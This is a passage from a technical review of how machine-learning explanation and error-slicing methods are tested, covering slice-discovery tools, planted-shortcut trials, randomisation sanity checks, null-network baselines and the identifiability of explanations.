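Johnson and colleagues had to find matching images partly by hand, which is slow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to find matching texts. Its program, SemSlicer, turns a description such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question. A large language model can improve the question and answer it for a few examples, and a smaller, cheaper one then answers it for every text in the dataset. SemSlicer finds comments about Turkey or Saudi Arabia that a search for the word "Muslim" would miss.

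On 26 slices whose members were already known, the best version of SemSlicer, in which a person helped write the question, had an average F1 score of 76%. (F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice that the program finds.) Finding one slice in 6,000 comments with this version cost under $10, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers. The classifiers under study did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices. Testing them on SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven weaknesses, but also falsely indicated an eighth. So even imperfect slices can be good enough to check a hypothesis, although mistakes about which texts belong can create an apparent weakness.

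Language models can also propose the descriptions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a tested language model's failures by how the model failed, and uses a second model to describe each group. For failures at the edge of a group, it also gives the second model similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. This should help prevent descriptions that fit the correct answers equally well, but it doesn't measure how often the tested model fails on all the questions that fit a description.

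### Slices built from named properties

Another approach is to name the properties first. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose properties that might matter, such as an object's colour or the clutter behind it. Every image is then labelled with these properties, and a program checks combinations of three that occur in at least ten images. For a bear classifier, one weak slice was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears.

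Each slice contains every image with the labels that define it, so the algorithm can't pick out just the errors, as in the example with hair. But it checks so many slices that some can look weak by chance. Chen and colleagues counted a slice as weak if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below average, and found 1,086 such slices for one bear classifier. On separate test images, that type of classifier was right 78% of the time. Even if its errors were random, about one in twenty groups of ten images would count as weak.

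Other results suggest that many of the weaknesses were real. When Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier with 500 extra images from the weakest slices, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added 500 random images. They also asked GPT to name slices likely to be difficult, and accuracy on those slices was 18.4% lower on average. This is particularly good evidence because GPT was given no information about the classifier's results, so it couldn't have chosen the slices for their errors.

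*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) builds the properties into the network by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For each misclassified image, the method changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find those that most affect the answer. It then groups the errors by these concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

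The table shows what share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to a known weak group. All three methods analysed the same type of concept bottleneck model:

| Task | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Male and female faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

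Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE did better partly because it groups only errors. Accuracy within every slice is therefore zero, whatever the model's accuracy on the whole group. For example, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water, one of the known weak groups. The method also needs a list of concepts and a model built around them, so it doesn't directly explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

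### Testing the result of a long search

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early paper on slices, warned that many slices look bad by chance when samples are small, and compared several statistical corrections for testing many slices at once. Measuring the whole group in the original data doesn't solve this problem. If an algorithm tried hundreds of descriptions and chose "visible hair" because those photographs happened to include many errors, counting the same photographs again would give the same misleading result. New photographs would give a fairer test, because they played no part in choosing the description.

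Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how large this effect can be for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They list yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and split the questions into two sets. In the first set, they compare the model's error rates with and without each property. They then shuffle the yes-or-no labels among the questions to see how large a difference can arise by chance. If a property stands out from these shuffled "decoys", they test it on the second set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

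In one test, the model had to look up codes in linked tables. Its error rate on questions that required a chain of three lookups was higher than on questions that required one, by 67 percentage points in the first set and 48 in the second. The weakness was real, but it looked larger in the first set, which was used to find it.

By contrast, none of the 41 properties that Repantis and colleagues tested on 115 questions from a public benchmark of long documents passed even the first stage. A slice-search program did find a group of these questions with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, questions about documents dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the first set, but only 5 points lower in the second.

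The model's errors may still have been systematic, even though the audit confirmed no pattern in them. In simulations of an audit this small, a real difference of 15 points passed both stages only 4% of the time. The method confirmed a difference in 80% of simulations only when it was about 46 points.

The second set seems to matter more than the decoys. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, their method selected at least one pattern in 23% of simulated audits of the long-document benchmark. The second set reduced this to 8.5%. A standard statistical correction had lower rates, at 4.6% before the second set and 1.4% after it.

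Researchers can therefore use grouping to form hypotheses, but they need a fresh sample to test them. The sample must be large enough to detect a difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, a researcher needs about 200 photographs with hair and 200 without. The original data also limit which hypotheses researchers can form by grouping. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that statistical analysis may not reveal a type of failure that is rare in the evaluation data.

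If accuracy is also lower in the fresh sample, the classifier really does worse on photographs with visible hair, but the hair may not be the cause. To test whether it is, a researcher could digitally remove the hair and run the classifier again.

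## Trials where the right answer is known

When a search for shortcuts finds nothing, either the network has none or the method missed them. To tell which, researchers need a network with a known shortcut, so they plant one. They alter the training data so that an irrelevant mark predicts a label, train a network on it, and confirm that the network relies on the mark. Then they check whether an explanation method reveals the mark to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

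### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this design on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and always tied it to a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag went with "pre-puberty".

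To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it didn't assign to that class, added the signal, and measured

P( network now gives the class tied to the signal | it gave another class before )

They called a network "spurious" if this was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

The trials tested three types of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers. The second was TCAV's concept scores. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on a test image.

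For the maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays and the tag:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
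| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps pick out the tag if the user happens to look at a tagged image. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, although the normal network ignores the tag. With dog breeds, the normal network's gradient map resembled the tag slightly more (0.76) than the shortcut network's did (0.71). Someone who saw either map could easily conclude that the network relied on the tag.

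The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this user. This conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, where the two networks' maps look much alike. The other figures are harder to interpret, because they count as weak similarity by the researchers' own rule. Those maps differ, but maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

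On the blurred backgrounds, the maps failed even when the user knew what to look for. Their similarity to the correct map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, under another name.

TCAV did better on false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it didn't flag them in normal networks. But it missed the blur, and when the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the shortcut network's scores did not differ significantly from the normal network's.

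The ranking of training images was the only type of explanation that picked up all three signals, including the blur. If the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images did too. The user still has to choose a test image that contains the signal and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common check on these rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The shortcut networks did better on this check than the normal ones, so the check could make a defective network look sound.

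### Would people have rejected the network?

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

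| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the shortcut network. Without a warning, people who saw either the maps or the TCAV scores gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the shortcut network a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations therefore raised some doubt about the shortcut network, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it describes the methods as ineffective for everyone who had no warning. However, a 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a hospital from using the network.

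### What a trained classifier can find in the same explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the second classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. An explanation method's score is this classifier's accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

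The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from each kind of network, the lowest average loss any classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to give a reliable estimate of D.

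They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. The ranges below cover the three signals:

| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Ranked training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

In the three-dimensional images, the maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, though a person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual.

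Cardozo and colleagues also show a weakness in the similarity measure. On invented explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map, where a perfect map scored 1. The images were mostly blank, with simple shapes, which may exaggerate the problem, but similarity scores like those in the hand X-ray table still aren't reliable on their own. The new measure gave the noise maps 51%, close to what guessing would give.

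The two papers mostly don't conflict, because they address different questions. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person with one network would notice a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the explanations contain any trace of it, and they accept that people often can't see the trace. But their findings count against any claim that explanations of ordinary images contain no evidence of a hidden shortcut.

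Calling the shortcut in the second experiment "unknown" is also generous. The classifier received no description of the signal, but it was trained on explanations from 140 networks labelled by whether they had learned that signal. An engineer with one suspect network has no such labelled examples. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then check whether it detects one that relies on noise. This would also help rule out the possibility that the classifier had learned some incidental effect of training on altered images.

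### Finding a shortcut and then removing it

An explanation that has really found a shortcut should help someone remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares five ways of removing shortcuts. It uses nine datasets, built from the five tasks on which Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested repair with counterfactuals: squares, smiles, blond hair, tumours and follicles. Each of the first four tasks has two versions, with a planted shortcut arranged differently in each. In these eight versions, the shortcut fails in only 8 of 800 training images for a given class, and in 2 of the 200 images used to choose between settings.

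The results below are averaged over the nine datasets. The first column of numbers weights the four combinations of class and shortcut equally, and the second covers only the combination on which the classifier did worst.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
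| Group DRO | Continues training, with more weight on groups that have high losses | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the activations | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactuals that a teacher has checked | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The last three methods use explanations, and on average they did better than the first two. Some of that advantage comes from the set-up. Only CFKD used a teacher trained on data without the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse images that the classifier had already memorised, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. One of the study's two researchers, Sidney Bender, also helped to devise CFKD. CFKD failed completely on one version of the tumour data, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. The edited images looked plausible, and the researchers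 couldn't work out what was wrong with them.

Every method except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut. The researchers supplied the true labels for the results above, then tried to obtain labels with spectral relevance analysis, which groups attribution maps. They got a full set of usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect for the squares. For smiles, where the shortcut was how bold a copyright tag looked, the analysis put 30 unsmiling faces in the "bold" group, but only 6 belonged there.

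This trial wasn't blind either, because the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. They tried many settings and usually had to draw the boundaries between groups by hand because automatic grouping failed. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have got the same labels. Poor labels can also do harm. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from the maps.

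Sometimes the method found features that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture, which occurred in only one class, and it grouped faces by background colour instead of by sex. The researchers counted these as distractions from the planted shortcut. They might have been the most useful results for an engineer looking for unknown problems, but the researchers didn't test whether the classifiers relied on either feature.

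### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are usually simpler than natural ones. A tag is in one place and has no connection with the age of a hand. The one natural shortcut in the reproducibility study was follicle size, which tends to increase as the follicle matures. Many follicles are also close to the line between "small" and "large". The repair methods ranked differently on this shortcut. Deep feature reweighting, the weakest on average, came second with 82.7%, just behind CFKD's 83.9%. Only about 150 images were available for testing, so the exact order means little, but CFKD no longer had the large advantage it had on the planted shortcuts. Deep feature reweighting probably benefited from having 93 images per group to retrain on instead of 8.

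Natural shortcuts can also be weaker than the ones in these trials. Winkler and colleagues tested a skin-lesion classifier with scale bars, and we can use the benign moles to estimate its score on Adebayo and colleagues' measure. The score is 1 for the most harmful bar. With the mildest of the four harmful bars, the network switched to malignant for between 47 and 60 of the 94 moles it had called benign, a score of 0.50 to 0.64. That is a serious fault in a medical product, but Adebayo and colleagues' trial would have excluded the network for that bar because it would have counted as neither "spurious" nor "normal".

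A method that misses a strong, isolated, planted signal is unlikely to do well on a subtle natural one of the same kind. Success on planted signals is weaker evidence about how a method will do on natural ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, for example, activation-reading tools that had done well on planted habits didn't help with ordinary behaviour.

Testing on natural shortcuts has its own bias, because researchers can only use shortcuts that people have already found. These are likely to be ones that a doctor can easily see and name, such as rulers and drains.

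### Can people predict the network better?

In another kind of trial, which needs no shortcut, researchers show people an explanation, ask them to predict what the network will do in a new case, and then run the network to get the right answer.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did this for feature visualisations in their 2021 paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* A program makes a feature visualisation by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Supporters believe that these pictures isolate what causes the unit to respond, while ordinary photographs may mislead. For instance, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also respond to most photographs of dogs'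 faces.

Each participant saw nine reference pictures for a unit, then two copies of a new photograph with a square patch covering a different part of each. One patch was where it lowered the unit's response the most, and the other where it lowered it the least. The participant had to choose the copy with the stronger response. Each condition had 50 participants recruited online, and the two lead researchers also did every trial themselves:

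| Reference pictures | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs with the strongest response | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. The visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. People who saw no reference pictures were already right 60% of the time, and choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. Without the no-picture condition, the 67% scored with visualisations would have looked like much better evidence that people had understood the units.

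The test covers only one kind of change, a patch of fixed size, and units in a single network. Results varied a lot between units. The task was fairly easy for one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but for many others people did little better than chance. Zimmermann and colleagues point out a more basic limit, that you usually can't infer what a function does elsewhere from where it reaches its maximum.

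### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In the trials so far, the networks did things people could already do. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person, so an explanation of its moves might teach experts something new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that were new to experts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

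The method searches AlphaZero's activations for concepts, whereas TCAV starts from a concept that a person has named. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a direction in its activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen continuation scored higher than inferior ones at every step. Each direction is a candidate concept, and the positions that fit it serve as examples.

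Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Can it be taught?** An early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the finished version's move in these positions, trained on some of the examples and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** The researchers compared how well they could reconstruct the direction from activations in AlphaZero's own games and in games between people. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

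In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

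| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that split of results. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it probably wasn't luck.

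It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or learned more generally that AlphaZero tends to play slow, surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to this effect. In the experiment with the early version of AlphaZero, some copies served as a control by training on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on the concept's test positions than copies that trained on its examples. The grandmasters had no such comparison. If another group had studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions and improved by the same amount, the concepts would have added nothing.

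## Random networks, rival explanations and agreement between methods

With planted shortcuts and chess puzzles, researchers knew the right answer and could check explanations against it. Usually nobody knows it, but researchers can still run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, look for other explanations that fit equally well, or compare the results of several methods.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

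In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's heat maps with maps made after they replaced its weights with random numbers. If the two maps look the same, the trained network's map can't be showing what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of an image classifier in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and made new saliency maps after each step. Gradient maps changed a great deal, as did maps from GradCAM, which finds important regions using the activations and gradients of a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, barely changed even when every weight was random.

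With integrated gradients and with the gradient multiplied by the input, people could still make out the bird in one of the test pictures after several steps, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so they score zero whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit.

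In a second check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, although the networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Someone who sees the edges of a bird highlighted could easily think that the network had recognised the bird.

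Later work showed that the result of the randomisation check depends on details such as the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports four measures of similarity for the same maps. For RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests that nothing changed. But the correlation between their pixel rankings was −0.08, and the top tenth of pixels in each map overlapped by 10%, as expected for unrelated maps. Smooth maps have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight.

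Whether a method passes the random-network test also depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, most maps will highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

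Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two further criticisms. First, a method that outputs new random static every time would score very well, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Gradient maps of deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they do so well. Second, when researchers randomise only the layers nearest the output, the earlier layers still filter the image. If those earlier layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't use the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation also did better than gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They conclude that researchers should not rank methods by this check alone.

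That is right about ranking, but a map that stays the same when every weight is random is still little use for finding faults in a particular network. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an image of random static would also pass.

Randomisation tests are now fairly standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes the result of at least one such test among the items to report. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, randomises the weights with five different seeds and, as controls, compares the random networks' maps with each other and with the input. These comparisons show how similar maps are when no learning is involved.

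### Testing a result against null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to language models. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its words. They then found the main directions in which each layer's activations varied and tested whether any correlated with the review being positive. Several correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 level.

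A standard correction for multiple tests removes those. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "excellent" and "terrible" still lead to different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

For a claim about what training added, the score to beat is therefore a null network's, not a coin's. The test works as follows:

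1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Calculate it for the trained network.
3. Make B null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights, and repeat the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe.
4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the trained one.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

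If the trained network were just one more random network, it would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring higher than all B null networks. With 20 null networks, a trained network that beats them all has p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, which is below 0.05. If one null network matches its score, p rises to 2/21 ≈ 0.095.

More null networks allow smaller p-values, which matters when a researcher runs many tests. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs at least 239 null networks, because with fewer, even a perfect result can't reach the threshold.

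The researchers ran the test with 100 null networks on three properties that probes can read:

| Property | Model | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat the null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | All | Final layers |

In the top row, the probe found no clear sign that BERT's activations carry more information about sentiment than a random network passes along from the words themselves. This doesn't show that the activations lack information about sentiment.

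The choice of null network determines what the test measures. In the test on places, the null networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced that figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The comparison therefore isolates what the layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the effect of training as a whole.

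A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, where the concepts are quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values among the points destroys the smoothness, so every smooth concept beats its shuffled version. The paper instead compares each network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

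*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. For at least 15 of them, large effects vanished under strict null controls. One of the largest effects in the study appeared in all six parts of the data but held up under these controls in only one.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

The expected error L(e) = E[ D( q(network), Sₑ(q) ) ], by which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* scores an explanation's answers to a stated range of questions, helps to separate four problems that people often lump together as "fragility":

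- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search, like the correlations in the random BERT.
- **A poor class of explanations.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high L. No linear surrogate, for instance, can fit a network that responds to a ruler, an ink mark or both.
- **Several explanations that fit equally well.** Two or more incompatible explanations share the lowest L.
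- **Measuring something other than what is claimed.** A researcher measures whether a probe can read a property and reports that the network uses it.

Larger samples, corrections and confidence intervals address estimation error. Reporting the lowest L that any permitted explanation achieved shows when the whole class of permitted explanations is poor. Tests on null networks reveal many, but not all, of the cases where the measurement doesn't match the claim.

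*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a problem that null controls miss when researchers name the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. A feature is often named after a word that is unusually frequent where the feature is active. The researchers required the word to be more than four times as frequent there as elsewhere, and none of the 16 null features met this threshold. But when they removed 405 strongly associated features one at a time, only 45% of the removals harmed the prediction of the named word significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity.

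So the names carry information, but often not the causal information a reader would assume. Removal can also miss real effects. In the two settings where a check of the removal test worked, the test detected 90% of the directions built to affect a word but supported 40% of the named features, so its limited sensitivity explains only a small part of the gap there. Counting a feature as supported if either removing it or switching it on had the expected effect raised the overall share of supported features to 70%.

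### When several explanations fit

A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a very small network to show how a task can fail to be identifiable. In a version of that network that detects rulers, neurons A and B both switch on when a photograph contains a ruler and stay off otherwise. The network outputs "malignant" if either is on.

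An explanation here is a list of the neurons that matter, and it predicts the output by treating every other neuron as permanently off:

| | Ruler | No ruler | No ruler, A switched on | No ruler, B switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | Malignant | Benign | Malignant | Malignant |
| Explanation: A and B | Malignant | Benign | Malignant | Malignant |
| Explanation: A only | Malignant | Benign | Malignant | Benign |
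| Explanation: B only | Malignant | Benign | Benign | Malignant |
| Explanation: neither | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |

If the questions cover only ordinary photographs, the first three explanations all have an error of zero. We can't choose between them by preferring the simplest, because "A only" and "B only" are equally simple and swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged. At this stage, we can say only that all three are consistent with the evidence.

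Switching the neurons on one at a time shows which explanation is right, since only "A and B" predicts every output correctly. Switching them off works too. If A is off and there is a ruler, the network still outputs "malignant", but "A only" predicts "benign".

The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the output. More photographs would never distinguish the three explanations, because they agree on every photograph. Distinguishing them requires asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

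Underspecification is a different problem, in which there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations allowed. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 300 sentences with 768 activations each. Because there are more weights than sentences, many different probes will usually fit every label but disagree about new sentences. The paper's remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by penalising large weights or limiting the probe to a few activations. More sentences would also help in this example. Restricting the explanations is an assumption about the network, so the researcher should report it.

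### Why beating a null network doesn't choose between rivals

In the example with two neurons, "A only" and "B only" each reproduce the output for every photograph. They have the same score, so a test against the same null networks gives them the same p-value. If each scores higher than all 20 null networks, both have p = 1/21. The result is good evidence that the network has learned something about rulers, but it can't favour one explanation over the other.

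The same thing happens in real models. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits, which are sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran a circuit-finding tool with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. About 48% of these circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

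Part of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, two analyses still disagreed about early, middle or late layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The tool's circuits therefore contained real information but still supported contradictory conclusions. The 27% average includes very large circuits, which all gave the same answer. The study covers only one model and one task, so the figure could be quite different for other models or tasks.

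Interventions don't always solve the problem either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

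Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that reproduced its output perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in each part were doing. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each at several places in the network. The advice to ask richer questions is good, but it may be very hard to follow in a large network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

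### Objections to treating explanations as statistics

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers several objections to this approach. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problems. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Others believe that a network really implements one particular algorithm, which researchers have to find. Even if they are right, they need identifiability more than anyone else, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

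A test of usefulness also needs a null for comparison, because without one it can reward an empty explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, users made better decisions with random highlights. For any claim about the network, this seems a convincing reply to the more practical objection that explanations only have to be useful. The paper accepts, though, that its demands don't apply to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand.

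In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2026) argue that post-hoc scores are not identifiable because ordinary training does nothing to make a model support them. For instance, researchers usually measure a word's importance by removing it, but the model may never have been trained on text with missing words. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, on text with words masked out, so that it has a trained response to a missing word.

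That makes the question better defined, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundant words. They define a word's score as the change in the output when that word is masked. If either of two words is enough for the answer, masking one may not change the output, so both can still score zero.

### Consistency and agreement

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for trusting an explanation when nobody knows the right answer. One concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

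if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d( X(z₁), X(z₂) ) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d( X(z₁), X(z₂) ) > δ′

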